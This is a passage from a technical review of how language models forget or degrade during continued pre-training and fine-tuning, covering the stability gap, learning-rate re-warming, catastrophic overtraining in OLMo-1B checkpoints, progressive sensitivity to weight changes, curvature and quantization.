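Forgetting can appear early in a run and then reverse. Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, trained two models on 50 billion tokens of medical text and tested them at regular intervals. The models were OpenLLaMA-3B and a version of TinyLlama-1.1B already trained on 3 trillion tokens. Both got worse at medical questions over the first 5 billion tokens, then recovered and ended up better than they started.

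The smaller Pythia-410M showed the same pattern on common-sense questions when the team trained it on general web text. Image recognition researchers had described such a drop and recovery in 2022 and named it the stability gap.

The published version, *Efficient Domain Continual pretraining by Mitigating the Stability Gap* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2025), averages five runs and reports that the early drop is statistically significant. Perplexity on medical encyclopedia entries fell throughout, so during that drop the models were getting better at predicting medical text while getting worse at answering medical questions.

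Guo and colleagues explain this by dividing the gradient into two parts:

$$G = \alpha\,G_{\text{plasticity}} + (1-\alpha)\,G_{\text{stability}}$$

The plasticity part moves the weights towards lower loss on the new material, while the stability part moves them towards keeping old abilities. At the start, the model has just learned the old material, so its loss there is near a minimum and the stability part is close to zero. The plasticity part is large and almost unopposed. As the old abilities get worse, the stability part grows and begins to restore them, while the plasticity part shrinks because the model has learned much of the new material.

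In the image experiments, the stability part came from replayed examples of the old task. Guo and colleagues used no replay in their basic runs, but they argue that medical text contains plenty of ordinary language, which serves the same purpose.

They offer two pieces of evidence for this explanation. OpenLLaMA-3B's common-sense scores also fell and then recovered during the medical training. Early in the run, the weights in the bottom five layers changed over 1.35 times as much, relative to their size, as those in the top five. The team took this difference to mean that the top layers, which they associate with following instructions, initially lacked a strong enough stability gradient. The weight changes are indirect evidence, since the layers could change at different rates for other reasons.

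The medical scores are also weak evidence of lost knowledge. OpenLLaMA-3B started within a point of 25% on three of the four tests, about what guessing would give, so those scores had little room to fall. Most of the early drop probably came from the fourth test, PubMedQA, where the model started at 68.4%. On that test, the model answers questions about research abstracts with yes, no or maybe, so a change in how it answers could lower its score without any loss of medical knowledge.

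Because of the gap, a developer who stops after a few billion tokens may measure the low point and conclude that the text was harmful. Training longer doesn't guarantee much of a gain, though. After all 50 billion tokens, OpenLLaMA-3B's average medical score had risen only from 36.2% to 37.4%.

Llama-3-8B did not fully recover when Guo and colleagues trained it on medical text with their improved method. Its average medical score ended slightly below where it began, even though its perplexity on medical text was much lower. They attributed this to Meta not having published the model's original mixture of training text, which their method tries to imitate. TinyLlama had even more pre-training tokens per parameter and did recover, which suggests that heavy pre-training was not the cause.

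### Why raising the learning rate increases the loss

Developers usually finish pre-training at a very low learning rate. Each training step uses a gradient from one batch of text, which is only a noisy estimate of the best direction to move the weights. At a high rate, this noise keeps the weights from reaching the lowest loss they could, and lowering the rate lets them get closer to it.

A model with a single weight θ shows the effect. Suppose its loss is ½*h*θ², where *h* sets how steep the valley is, and each gradient contains random noise with variance σ². At a small learning rate η, each step reduces the variance *v* of the weight by about 2η*hv* and adds η²σ² of new variance. These balance when *v* = ησ²/(2*h*), which gives an average loss of

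$$\tfrac{1}{2}hv = \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{4}$$

The extra loss is proportional to the learning rate, so cutting the rate tenfold removes nine tenths of it. This is a simplified explanation of why the loss drops so sharply at the end of pre-training.

*Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues, 2024) found that the low learning rate at the end of pre-training must be raised again for models to learn a new dataset well. The team re-warmed the models by raising the rate to about its original peak, then lowered it again. A lower peak reduced forgetting, but the models also learned less from the new text.

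Raising the learning rate brings the noise back, and the loss rises within relatively few steps. In the one-weight example, this happens even if the training text doesn't change. Bethune and colleagues' constant *E* appears to capture this effect in real models. Their pre-training ended at a hundredth of the peak rate, and they ran the second stage at a thirtieth, about three times as high. *E* was 0.05–0.06 for every kind of text. They attribute it to the higher rate undoing some of the benefit of the earlier decay, and note that this happens even when a model continues training only on its original kind of text.

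For the largest model on scientific papers, *E* makes up more than half of the predicted 0.11 rise in loss, and replay can't remove that part. Bethune and colleagues also kept the learning rate constant throughout the second stage, so the loss couldn't recover through another decay.

In the one-weight example, all of the extra loss disappears when the learning rate comes down. A real model may not recover completely, because its weights also move towards values that suit the new text while the rate is high, and lowering the rate doesn't move them back.

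Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest that the lasting damage can be small. Their models had 405 million and 10 billion parameters, and each stage of training used at least 100 billion tokens. When the team re-warmed the learning rate, decayed it again and replayed some of the old text, the further-trained models matched models trained from scratch on the old and new text together, in final loss and average benchmark scores. This took 5% replay for new English text and 25% for German text, and the team tested German only on the smaller model. Because they combined all three techniques, we can't tell from these results how much of the recovery came from the decay and how much from replay.

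*EvoLM* gives a rough estimate of how much learning-rate decay improves benchmark scores. It compared a model that had finished training on 40 billion tokens with a copy saved at the same point of a longer run, when the learning rate was still near its peak. The finished model scored 49.4% on the general tests and the saved copy 49.1%, so if re-warming only undid the decay, it would lower these scores only slightly. After fine-tuning, the gap was much wider on the easiest maths problems, where the finished model found a correct answer within 16 attempts 18.0% of the time, compared with 9.4% for the saved copy.

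Re-warming could also contribute to the stability gap, since both involve early damage followed by recovery. It is probably not the whole cause, because a higher learning rate should also raise the loss on medical text, at least at first, and Guo and colleagues saw perplexity on that text fall steadily. However, their regular measurements were 5 billion tokens apart, so they could have missed a brief rise.

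### Can familiar text make a model worse?

Two related studies in 2024 found that training a model on a topic can make it worse at predicting unseen text on that same topic. In one, *Adaptation Odyssey in LLMs*, Öncel, Bethge and colleagues (2024) trained several sizes of GPT-2, along with OLMo-1B and LLaMA-7B, on narrow topics from Wikipedia and from scientific papers. They trained a separate copy of each model on each topic for one pass through its text, then measured perplexity on unseen text from that topic. The models improved on the scientific topics, which were mostly physics and mathematics, but got worse on Wikipedia topics such as agriculture, history and philosophy.

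The effect was smaller in larger models. It appeared in both OLMo-1B, which had about 3,000 first-stage tokens per parameter, and LLaMA-7B, which had about 140, so it wasn't limited to heavily trained models. The paper's main charts show only the 20 topics with the most extreme changes, so they show that such harm can happen but not how common it is.

Much of the damage was to predictions of a few tokens that had little to do with the topic of the new text. In OLMo-1B, line breaks, which are among the most common tokens, had some of the largest increases in perplexity. The model got worse at predicting them whatever the topic, even when it got better at predicting words related to the topic, such as "asymptotic" and "projections" after training on particle physics.

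A few common tokens can easily outweigh a small improvement everywhere else. In an invented example, line breaks make up 3% of a text:

Line breaks make up 3% of the tokens, and the loss on them rises by 3.0, which adds 0.03 × 3.0 = 0.090 to the average loss. The loss on all other tokens falls by 0.05, which subtracts 0.97 × 0.05 ≈ 0.049. The average loss therefore rises by 0.041, and perplexity rises by about 4%.

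The model in this example has become better at predicting 97% of the text, yet its overall perplexity is worse.

### Possible explanations

The Wikipedia text may have been too familiar to teach the models anything. Öncel and colleagues compared numerical summaries of the texts' content and found that the Wikipedia topics were closer to the models' original training data than the scientific papers were. Familiarity could explain why the models gained little, but it doesn't explain why they got worse. GPT-2 is also unlikely to have memorized the articles, because OpenAI removed Wikipedia pages from its training data.

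Some of the damage may occur because the new text is poorer than the original mixture. *Investigating Continual Pretraining in Large Language Models* (Yıldız, Punia and colleagues, 2024) suggests that models already trained on large, high-quality datasets may generalize less well after training on certain Wikipedia topics. Narrow or low-quality text could harm a model's general ability, but the model should still get better at predicting similar text. In some GPT-2 runs, the loss rose even on passages the model had just been trained on, which poor text alone doesn't seem to explain.

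Formatting fits the evidence better, because much of the harm was on line breaks. If the training software handled line breaks differently from the testing software, the model would learn the wrong pattern and do worse even on passages from its own training set. The models would also do worse on line breaks in scientific text, but they had more to learn from that text, so the gains could hide the damage. This explanation is speculative, since neither study checked for such a mismatch.

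The training settings may also have contributed. Both studies used a learning rate of 0.00005 for GPT-2. Yıldız and colleagues used small batches of 16 passages and a dropout rate of 0.2, which randomly switched off a fifth of the signals in parts of the network at each training step. Smaller batches and dropout both make gradients noisier, so these settings could raise the loss in much the same way as re-warming.

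For LLaMA-7B, the learning rate was 0.000005, below its rate at the end of pre-training, so re-warming alone can't explain the harm to that model. Yıldız and colleagues also tried batches four times larger with GPT-2. This barely changed the average results when the topics came in random order, which is some evidence against small batches as the main cause. They did not report repeating the harmful Wikipedia runs without dropout or with a range of learning rates.

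### Training on 159 topics in a row

Yıldız and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models on 159 topics one after another, for a total of 6.6 billion tokens. With the topics in random order, average perplexity across all of them fell from 27.9 to 22.5 for the smallest model and from 17.4 to 15.2 for the largest. These averages improved even though they describe further training of a "converged" model, one that has already learned its original data well, as a risk.

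The order of the text mattered a great deal. When the team grouped similar topics together, starting with Wikipedia and moving on to scientific papers, the models did well on the scientific topics but forgot much of what they had learned about the Wikipedia topics. When the team reversed the order, the models did well on the Wikipedia topics at the expense of the scientific ones.

Models from later in the random sequence also forgot more of what they had just learned than models from earlier in it. Yıldız and colleagues took this as a sign that the models were running out of capacity for new information. The result gives some support to the over-training hypothesis, since models with a longer training history forgot more. But the topics were shuffled only once, so the later ones may have been easier to forget. The extra training was also on a series of narrow topics rather than on more general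 text.

The two studies share three authors and appear to include the same training curves, so they do not independently confirm that familiar text does harm.

### What later experiments add

A year later, Bethune and colleagues included Wikipedia among their 12 kinds of text. In every run, the loss on unseen text of the new kind fell at first and rose only once the model began to overfit. Models therefore don't always get worse at familiar text from the start. Their models used a different training set and a learning rate chosen for stability, and did not use the dropout setting that Yıldız and colleagues reported.

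Wikipedia did the least damage of the four kinds of text in the table above, which is consistent with the 2024 work because Bethune and colleagues measured how much the models forgot of their original training text, while Öncel and colleagues measured how well the models predicted the new text. Training on familiar text can cause little forgetting and still bring so little benefit that a small disruption leaves the model worse at predicting that text.

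The learning rate also affects the damage when the new text resembles the model's earlier training data. Much of the text in the 2026 study of recent web pages was of this kind, and OLMo-2-1B lost more of its existing abilities at a higher learning rate than at a very low one.

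## Does longer pre-training leave a model worse after fine-tuning?

Researchers can compare different lengths of pre-training without training several large models from scratch by using checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at intervals during pre-training. A few developers publish them. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of three open models, and their best-known result comes from one of these, OLMo-1B.

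### How the experiment worked

Springer and colleagues took six checkpoints from each of OLMo-1B, OLMo-2-7B and LLM360-Amber-7B. The OLMo-1B checkpoints ranged from 41 billion to 3.1 trillion tokens. The team fine-tuned every checkpoint separately on three datasets:

- Anthropic-HH contains about 180,000 instructions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The team trained only on the preferred answers.
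- TULU is a mixture of instruction datasets, from which the team drew 200,000 examples.
- LLaVA teaches a language model to answer questions about images. It first trains a connector between an image-recognition network and the language model, then trains the language model too.

The team tried seven learning rates for the instruction datasets, from 0.000001 to 0.0002, and five for LLaVA. For each checkpoint, they kept the rate that gave the best result on the new task, as a developer would. This should be fairer to the later checkpoints than using one fixed rate. Each reported score is an average over three fine-tuning runs.

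Springer and colleagues measured instruction following with AlpacaEval, in which a larger language model compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The usual opponent is GPT-4, but a 1-billion-parameter model beats it so rarely that differences between checkpoints would hardly show. They instead compared each model with a reference model of the same architecture, fine-tuned on the same data, so a score of 50% means that a model is as good as the reference.

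For image training, the researchers averaged scores on five tests of answering questions about pictures. They measured old abilities on ten general benchmarks by their count, though they name only eight, including ARC (school science questions), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage).

### What happened to OLMo-1B

Before fine-tuning, OLMo-1B kept improving on general benchmarks up to 3 trillion tokens of pre-training. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, however, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval and about 2% lower on ARC than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint. Its scores were about the same as those of the 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint, which had half as much pre-training.

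The drop on AlpacaEval matters because forgetting alone would not obviously cause it. The longer-trained model had lost more general ability and had also become slightly worse at the task it was being fine-tuned for.

After image training, by contrast, the score on picture questions kept rising with longer pre-training, but general abilities suffered more. On PIQA, the longer-trained model lost so much that it ended up worse than a shorter-trained one. On ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande (a test of working out what a pronoun refers to), the gap between the base model and the fine-tuned one widened, so the longer-trained model forgot more but did not necessarily end up with a lower score.

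Springer and colleagues put the inflection point for OLMo-1B at about 2.5 trillion tokens. That figure is rough because they tested no checkpoint between 2.35 and 3.09 trillion.

### The 7-billion-parameter models

Springer and colleagues ran the same fine-tuning and tests on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and saw no such reversal up to 3 trillion tokens of pre-training. This could mean that larger models are less prone to the problem, or that 3 trillion tokens is not much training for a model of that size.

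If the number of tokens per parameter is what counts, the OLMo-1B result gives a rough prediction:

> 2.5 trillion tokens ÷ 1 billion parameters = 2,500 tokens per parameter
> 2,500 × 7 billion parameters = 17.5 trillion tokens

None of the 7B checkpoints came close to that. The last column below shows how much pre-training would give a 1-billion-parameter model the same ratio:

| Model | Range of checkpoints | Tokens per parameter at the last one | Equivalent for a 1B model |
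|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 0.04–3.1 trillion | about 3,100 | 3.1 trillion |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.08–3.9 trillion | about 560 | 0.56 trillion |
| LLM360-Amber-7B | 0.12–1.3 trillion | about 190 | 0.19 trillion |

At 0.56 trillion tokens, OLMo-1B was still well short of the point where its fine-tuned scores began to fall. Based on the ratio, we would therefore expect no reversal in the 7B models, but we would also see none if 7B models never suffered one. Springer and colleagues leave open whether a reversal would appear with more pre-training. They draw no separate conclusion about Amber-7B, which had the least training for its size and so was the least likely of the three to show a reversal.

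The calculation assumes that the threshold grows in proportion to model size, which nobody has tested on models of 1 billion parameters and above. The threshold could instead depend on the total number of tokens, or grow faster or slower than the model. It also differs between tasks, since OLMo-1B's PIQA score fell but its picture score never did. If the ratio holds, an 8-billion-parameter model would reach the threshold at 20 trillion tokens. Llama-3-8B, trained on 15 trillion, would be below it, and Qwen3-8B, trained on 36 trillion, would be far above it.

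### How strong is the OLMo-1B result?

The claim that real models suffer catastrophic overtraining depends mainly on one small model, OLMo-1B, and specifically on the difference between its last two checkpoints. Repeating the fine-tuning three times shows how much the results vary between runs. But all three runs started from the same saved weights, so they can't show whether a second OLMo-1B, pre-trained on the same text in a different order, would decline at the same point or at all.

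The differences are also small. If the team used AlpacaEval's standard set of 805 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a sampling error of about 1.8 points:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{805}} \approx 0.018$$

A 3-point gap on that test alone would be weak evidence. Scores on ARC, PIQA and HellaSwag also fell, which strengthens the case, although these benchmarks test overlapping skills and so aren't fully independent.

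The learning rate tuning may have been less fair than it appears. The candidate rates jump from 0.00001 to 0.00005. If the best rate for the last checkpoint was 0.00002, the team could not have chosen it, and might have measured a decline that finer tuning would have reduced. The team also chose the rate by its AlpacaEval score, with no penalty for forgetting. A developer who cared about general abilities might choose a lower rate and lose less of them.

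The difference in learning rate between checkpoints, noted earlier, could bias the comparison either way. Qi and colleagues found that partway checkpoints did worse than finished models, and they warn against treating the two as equivalent. Their result suggests that an OLMo-1B whose training finished at 2.3 trillion tokens might have beaten the checkpoint, which would make the reversal larger. But if the falling learning rate is what makes models fragile, the finished model would have been more fragile than the checkpoint, and the reversal might shrink or disappear.

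### An earlier study of the same checkpoints

A year earlier, Sun and Dredze (2024) had fine-tuned checkpoints from the same OLMo-1B run in *Amuro & Char* and reported no reversal. They trained separate copies to summarize news, write questions, judge whether one sentence follows from another, and recognize paraphrases, using 6,000 examples per task. They also fine-tuned each checkpoint on a newer version of TULU.

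Fine-tuning did not improve any checkpoint on tasks that the base model had already learned, such as HellaSwag. It helped a great deal on tasks where the base model never improved during pre-training, and later checkpoints reached higher scores after fine-tuning. Sun and Dredze concluded that the model had been learning something useful that showed only after fine-tuning. This benefit levelled off at around step 424,000, or about 1.8 trillion tokens. They suggested that developers with small budgets could therefore stop pre-training early, but they did not take the plateau as a sign that continuing would do harm.

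Sun and Dredze saw a lot of forgetting, but it did not seem to depend on the length of pre-training. Copies of the model trained on classification tasks, where the answer is one of a few labels, lost an average of 61% of their score on tasks that required writing text, and this pattern appeared at every stage of pre-training. Copies trained on writing tasks kept their classification scores, but those scores had been close to chance, so they could not fall much.

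The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Both found that fine-tuned performance stopped improving well before the end of pre-training, and they differ only on whether it then fell. Sun and Dredze used a learning rate of 0.000002 for instruction training. That is near the bottom of the range that Springer and colleagues tried, and they saw declines mainly at higher rates. Sun and Dredze also did not repeat their fine-tuning runs, so they could easily have missed a change of two or three points. Their result shows that longer pre-training doesn't have to cause a large decline, but it can't rule out a small one.

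### A repeat with more checkpoints

The closest replication is by a separate team, Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*. They fine-tuned seven OLMo-1B checkpoints on Anthropic-HH and TULU. The checkpoints ranged from 1.4 to 3.1 trillion pre-training tokens and included two, at 2.5 and 2.7 trillion, that fill the gap in the original experiment. The team ran every setting three times, for a total of 630 fine-tuning runs.

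With ordinary fine-tuning, performance fell as pre-training got longer, as Springer and colleagues had found. The team then tried two gentler methods:

- With constant replay, half the weight in the loss went to the model's original kind of text throughout fine-tuning.
- With loss smoothing, training began on the original kind of text and shifted gradually to the instruction data over the first 16 to 128 steps.

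Both methods reduced the decline. Models fine-tuned with smoothing held steady or improved with longer pre-training, and the last checkpoint, which should have been the most damaged, gave the best result on TULU.

This result makes the original finding more credible, because the decline under ordinary fine-tuning is now unlikely to be an accident of one team's software. It also narrows the finding, because the last checkpoint evidently still had its gains from the extra pre-training, and a gentler start to fine-tuning preserved them. Patil and colleagues conclude that the damage depends partly on how the model moves from pre-training to fine-tuning. Their experiment otherwise has the same limits as the original, since it used the same pre-training run, similar data and an even coarser set of three learning rates.

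### Evidence from other models and tests

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) reports a milder result from another experiment with Anthropic-HH, which compared fine-tuned checkpoints over five runs each. With longer pre-training, the loss on unseen Anthropic-HH text fell steadily, while the loss on a different set of chat data levelled off or rose slightly. Chat models made from late checkpoints won nearly 50% of direct comparisons with the one made from the final checkpoint, so the last part of pre-training had made the chat model neither better nor worse. This result is closer to the plateau that Sun and Dredze found than to the decline on AlpacaEval.

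Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, extended the test to other released models, including SmolLM3-3B. They fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in pre-training for a fixed number of steps and measured how far general scores fell below those of the base model. At high fine-tuning learning rates, the drop was larger for later checkpoints, which they attribute to learning-rate decay.

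Rofin and colleagues' result supports the claim that forgetting grows with longer pre-training, and it doesn't depend on OLMo-1B alone. It doesn't establish that longer pre-training leaves a model worse after fine-tuning, because they compared checkpoints by the size of the drop rather than the final score. They also didn't report how well the fine-tuned models did on unseen instructions, so a developer couldn't use the result to choose between checkpoints.

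*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) tested for a related kind of fragility, whether a small disturbance early in fine-tuning leads to substantially different weights. Longer pre-training made small image models less sensitive to such disturbances, but it could make OLMo more sensitive when fine-tuned on school maths problems. This is only indirect evidence about lost abilities, because two runs can end up with very different weights and still perform equally well.

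Watts and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the original study, did find a reversal in much smaller models trained from scratch. They measured the trade-off between learning and forgetting, so a poor choice of learning rate is a less likely explanation. For their 60-million-parameter models, the best achievable loss on general text often began to rise once pre-training had gone far enough. The rise was clear after fine-tuning on code, music and maths text, three of the five datasets they tried.

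Roberts and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about heavy training, but they compared models of different sizes on a fixed budget, so the smaller models got more attempts at each question. After fine-tuning on SciQ, a set of science questions, a 149-million-parameter model found the right answer 56.1% of the time, compared with 29.0% for a 901-million-parameter model.

The small model was trained on about 190 tokens per parameter and the large one on only 5, so the result is little evidence of what happens beyond 2,500 tokens per parameter. The models had also just been trained on SciQ, so testing them on it didn't measure forgetting.

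### From fine-tuning to continued pre-training

These results don't carry over directly to continued pre-training, which involves much more training but usually on more familiar text.

Continued pre-training uses far more data than fine-tuning. In the replication by Patil and colleagues, fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH took 141 steps and used 37 million tokens, while fine-tuning on TULU used 127 million. The AstroSage model described earlier was trained on 6.6 billion tokens of astronomy text, about 180 times as many as the Anthropic-HH run, at a peak learning rate near the top of the range that Springer and colleagues tried. If the damage depends on how far the weights move, a reversal could occur earlier with continued pre-training.

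However, the text used in continued pre-training should limit the damage because it is more familiar to the model than conversations between a user and an assistant, which look quite unlike ordinary web pages. Many developers also use replay in continued pre-training, and constant replay was one of the two methods that reduced the decline in OLMo-1B. A long run also gives a model time to recover from early damage, as the medical models did, but 141 steps may be too few.

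The figure of 2.5 trillion tokens therefore doesn't show when continued pre-training becomes risky, even for OLMo-1B. The fine-tuning results do give a reason to suspect that a longer-trained model needs more careful handling during continued pre-training. A direct test would train each of the same checkpoints on several billion tokens of new text, with and without replay, tuning the learning rate each time. Sun and Dredze noted in 2024 that continued pre-training on a particular domain might lead to different conclusions from theirs.

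## Why does the same change to the weights do more damage later in training?

Springer and colleagues looked for the cause in the small models they had trained from scratch, all of which finished at a learning rate of zero. The longer a model had been pre-trained, the more damage a change of fixed size to its weights did. They call this effect progressive sensitivity.

### The noise test

The team trained models of each size on six amounts of web text, always with a peak learning rate of 0.0003. Most of the main results come from the 30-million-parameter model.

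Random noise is the simplest change to test. The team added a random number to every weight:

$$\tilde{\theta}_i = \theta_i + \gamma\, s_i\, z_i$$

Here *z* comes from a normal distribution with variance 1, γ sets the strength of the noise, and *s* is the typical size of the layer's weights before training. Because *s* comes from the untrained network, models of the same size get the same amount of noise however long they were trained. The team then compared perplexity on unseen web text with and without the noise.

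For noise of a given strength, the rise in perplexity grew steadily with the amount of pre-training. The rise in loss must have grown too. Longer-trained models start from a lower perplexity, so an equal rise in loss would add less perplexity to them.

Meanwhile the perplexity of the undamaged models kept falling, but more and more slowly. Perplexity after the noise was therefore U-shaped. It fell while the model was improving faster than its sensitivity was growing, then rose. The bottom of the U is the inflection point, and stronger noise moved it to a smaller token budget. Invented numbers show why:

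| Pre-training tokens | Loss without noise | Added by weak noise | Total | Added by noise twice as strong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 3.70 | 0.01 | 3.71 | 0.04 | 3.74 |
| 16 billion | 3.60 | 0.02 | 3.62 | 0.08 | 3.68 |
| 32 billion | 3.53 | 0.03 | 3.56 | 0.12 | 3.65 |
| 64 billion | 3.48 | 0.05 | 3.53 | 0.20 | 3.68 |
| 128 billion | 3.45 | 0.07 | 3.52 | 0.28 | 3.73 |

With weak noise, the longest-trained model is still the best, though the last doubling of training text barely improves it. The best model under strong noise is the one trained on 32 billion tokens. Both the base loss and the damage change smoothly throughout training, so the model doesn't change suddenly at that point.

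An inflection point therefore depends on both the model and the size of the later change. OLMo-1B's inflection point of 2.5 trillion tokens applies only to changes like the fine-tuning runs used to measure it. A run that changes the weights less might show no reversal at 3 trillion tokens, and one that changes them more might show it much earlier.

Random noise seems to be a useful stand-in for fine-tuning, even though training moves the weights in a direction that helps with the new text. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) applied a similar test to models trained with two optimizers, AdamW and the newer Muon. As the token budget grew, the advantage shifted from Muon to AdamW, both after fine-tuning and under noise. With strong enough noise, this shift came at smaller budgets in larger models, as it did after fine-tuning.

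### The same test with fine-tuning

Springer and colleagues then replaced the noise with fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. They used ten small datasets, including maths problems, computer code and film reviews, and went through each up to four times.

A fixed learning rate doesn't guarantee a fixed change to the weights, so the team measured how far the weights had moved. The distance was roughly proportional to the learning rate and didn't depend on the length of pre-training. Longer-trained models therefore forgot more because moving their weights about the same distance did more harm.

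At each learning rate, the rise in web-text perplexity grew with the length of pre-training, as it had with noise. At high rates, the final perplexity fell and then rose as pre-training lengthened, and the rise began earlier at higher rates. In some cases, perplexity on unseen examples of the new task also began to rise.

Springer and colleagues conjecture that progressive sensitivity is universal. The evidence for language models is fairly consistent, though *The Butterfly Effect* offers indirect evidence that small image models are an exception. The same paper also tested MultiBERT, a set of older language models that fill in missing words, and found no consistent improvement in stability. MultiBERT had gone through its training text about 100 times, so overfitting could explain that result.

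### What happens when the learning rate is tuned

In practice, developers tune the learning rate for each model. If a longer-trained model can learn the new task at a lower rate, its weights change less, which can offset its greater sensitivity. Springer and colleagues describe three cases, depending on how the best learning rate for the new task changes as pre-training gets longer.

They tried 27 learning rates on the small models, far more than on OLMo-1B, and again chose the one that gave the best result on the new task. The last column below sorts five of the six datasets in their main results by outcome:

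| Best learning rate as pre-training gets longer | New task | General web text | Datasets with this outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | Eventually worse | Eventually worse | RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) |
| Falls slowly | Keeps improving | Eventually worse | GSM8K (maths), Starcoder-Python (code), MR (film reviews) |
| Falls quickly | Keeps improving | Keeps improving | SIQA (questions about social situations) |

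The sixth dataset, TREC, involves sorting questions by type. Perplexity eventually got worse on that task but not on web text. None of the three cases predicts this, so the scheme is a simplification.

Tuning the learning rate doesn't reliably prevent the damage. General ability eventually declined on four of the six datasets even at the best rate for the new task. A lower rate could delay the decline, but the model would then learn the task less well.

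These results help explain why OLMo-1B did worse on some tests and not others. Longer pre-training hurts performance only when the model is sensitive to weight changes and the task still requires a large one. So a study can find no harm from longer pre-training just because its new text was easy to learn at a low learning rate.

### Curvature

One explanation for progressive sensitivity is that the loss rises more steeply around a longer-trained model. In the earlier example of a model with one weight, the loss was ½*h*θ², where *h* is the curvature, or how quickly the slope changes as the weight moves. Moving the weight a distance Δ from the minimum raises the loss by ½*h*Δ².

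A real model has a different curvature in every direction. For a small change Δ to all its weights, the loss on general text is approximately

$$L(\theta+\Delta) \approx L(\theta) + \nabla L(\theta)^{\top}\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top}H\Delta$$

*H*, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The middle term is the slope multiplied by the movement. After a long pre-training run the slope is small, because training has already moved the weights downhill until little slope remains. That leaves the last term. The curvature in the direction of the move is

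$$\kappa = \frac{\Delta^{\top}H\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert^{2}}$$

so the added loss is about half the squared distance times the curvature:

$$L(\theta+\Delta) - L(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^{2}\,\kappa$$

Suppose fine-tuning moves two models equally far, but the longer-trained one has five times the curvature:

> Shorter-trained model: ½ × 0.01 × 20 = 0.1
> Longer-trained model: ½ × 0.01 × 100 = 0.5

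If the extra pre-training had lowered the base loss from 3.50 to 3.45, the shorter-trained model would end at 3.60 and the longer-trained one at 3.95. The gain of 0.05 is far too small to offset the extra damage of 0.4. For both to end at 3.60, the longer-trained model's loss could rise by only 0.15, so its weights could move only about 55% as far.

The formula also shows how quickly the learning rate has to fall in the three cases above. The distance the weights move is roughly proportional to the learning rate, so the damage is roughly proportional to the curvature times the square of the rate. If longer pre-training makes the curvature four times as high, halving the rate keeps the damage the same. If the best rate falls more slowly than this, the damage grows, and eventually that growth can exceed the gains from pre-training.

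For noise, the relevant curvature is an average over all directions. Noise with variance λ² in each of *d* weights moves the model a squared distance of λ²*d* on average, and the average curvature is the trace of *H* (the sum of its diagonal entries) divided by *d*. The expected damage is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda^{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$$

Fine-tuning follows one direction, which can be much steeper or flatter than the average direction. The noise test alone therefore can't show that the curvature rises in the directions that matter for training.

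### Does the curvature formula work?

Watts and colleagues pre-trained 60-million-parameter models on five amounts of text, from 12 to 192 billion tokens, and fine-tuned them on code. They then measured the curvature along the line from each model's original weights to its fine-tuned ones. With the fine-tuning learning rate fixed at 0.0004, this curvature rose with the amount of pre-training, as the explanation requires.

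The team also compared the formula's predictions with the actual loss on general text after fine-tuning. The predicted loss was usually too high, making it a rough upper bound. It was close to the actual loss for models with little pre-training and for low fine-tuning learning rates, but the overestimate grew with more pre-training and higher learning rates. Estimating forgetting from the rise in curvature therefore overstates how much more a longer-trained model forgets, and the error is largest for the heavily trained models this report covers.

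The comparison between token budgets has another weakness. For each budget, Watts and colleagues chose the peak pre-training learning rate that gave the best base model, which was 0.001 for the two smallest budgets and 0.0003 for the largest. In separate runs, all on 192 billion tokens, they found that a lower peak rate gives a higher curvature. Some of the rise they attribute to longer training may therefore come from the lower peak rates. The noise test doesn't have this problem, because Springer and colleagues used the same peak rate for every model.

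Springer and colleagues had made a similar check and found an error in the opposite direction. They moved the weights of three models in a straight line towards their fine-tuned values, and in a random direction. The formula was accurate for very small moves, but for larger ones the actual loss was well above the prediction. They concluded that high curvature at the starting point is not enough to explain the damage, and that progressive sensitivity also depends on how the loss changes further away.

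The two checks used different tasks, pre-training text and model sizes, any of which could explain the disagreement. A formula based on the curvature at one point can also overestimate or underestimate forgetting, because the curvature may change as the weights move away from that point. Curvature is therefore a reasonable explanation of why longer-trained models are more fragile, but a poor predictor of how much a particular model will forget.

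That limit matters more for continued pre-training. Watts and colleagues tested the formula on fine-tuning runs of at most 10 million tokens, and billions of tokens could easily move the weights beyond the region where the approximation holds. The weights would also move in a different direction. If the new text resembles the old, the stability part of the gradient should push them towards flatter directions. Nobody has yet measured the curvature along the path of a long continued pre-training run on a large model.

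### Rounding the weights

Developers also often change a finished model's weights without further training, by rounding them so that the model needs less memory. This is called quantization. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes with 16 bits per weight, but only about 4 gigabytes with 4 bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values. If the largest weight in a group is 0.7, the available values might run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, and a weight of 0.234 would become 0.2.

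Rounding moves every weight a little, much as noise does, so progressive sensitivity predicts that it should do more harm to longer-trained models. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found exactly that. They trained models of 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, then rounded the weights with a standard method called GPTQ. Two other rounding methods gave the same trend. (Two members of the team also worked on the study by Springer and colleagues.)

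With their published constants, the rise in loss is approximately

$$\delta \propto \frac{D^{0.51}}{N^{0.34}}\,e^{-P/0.59}$$

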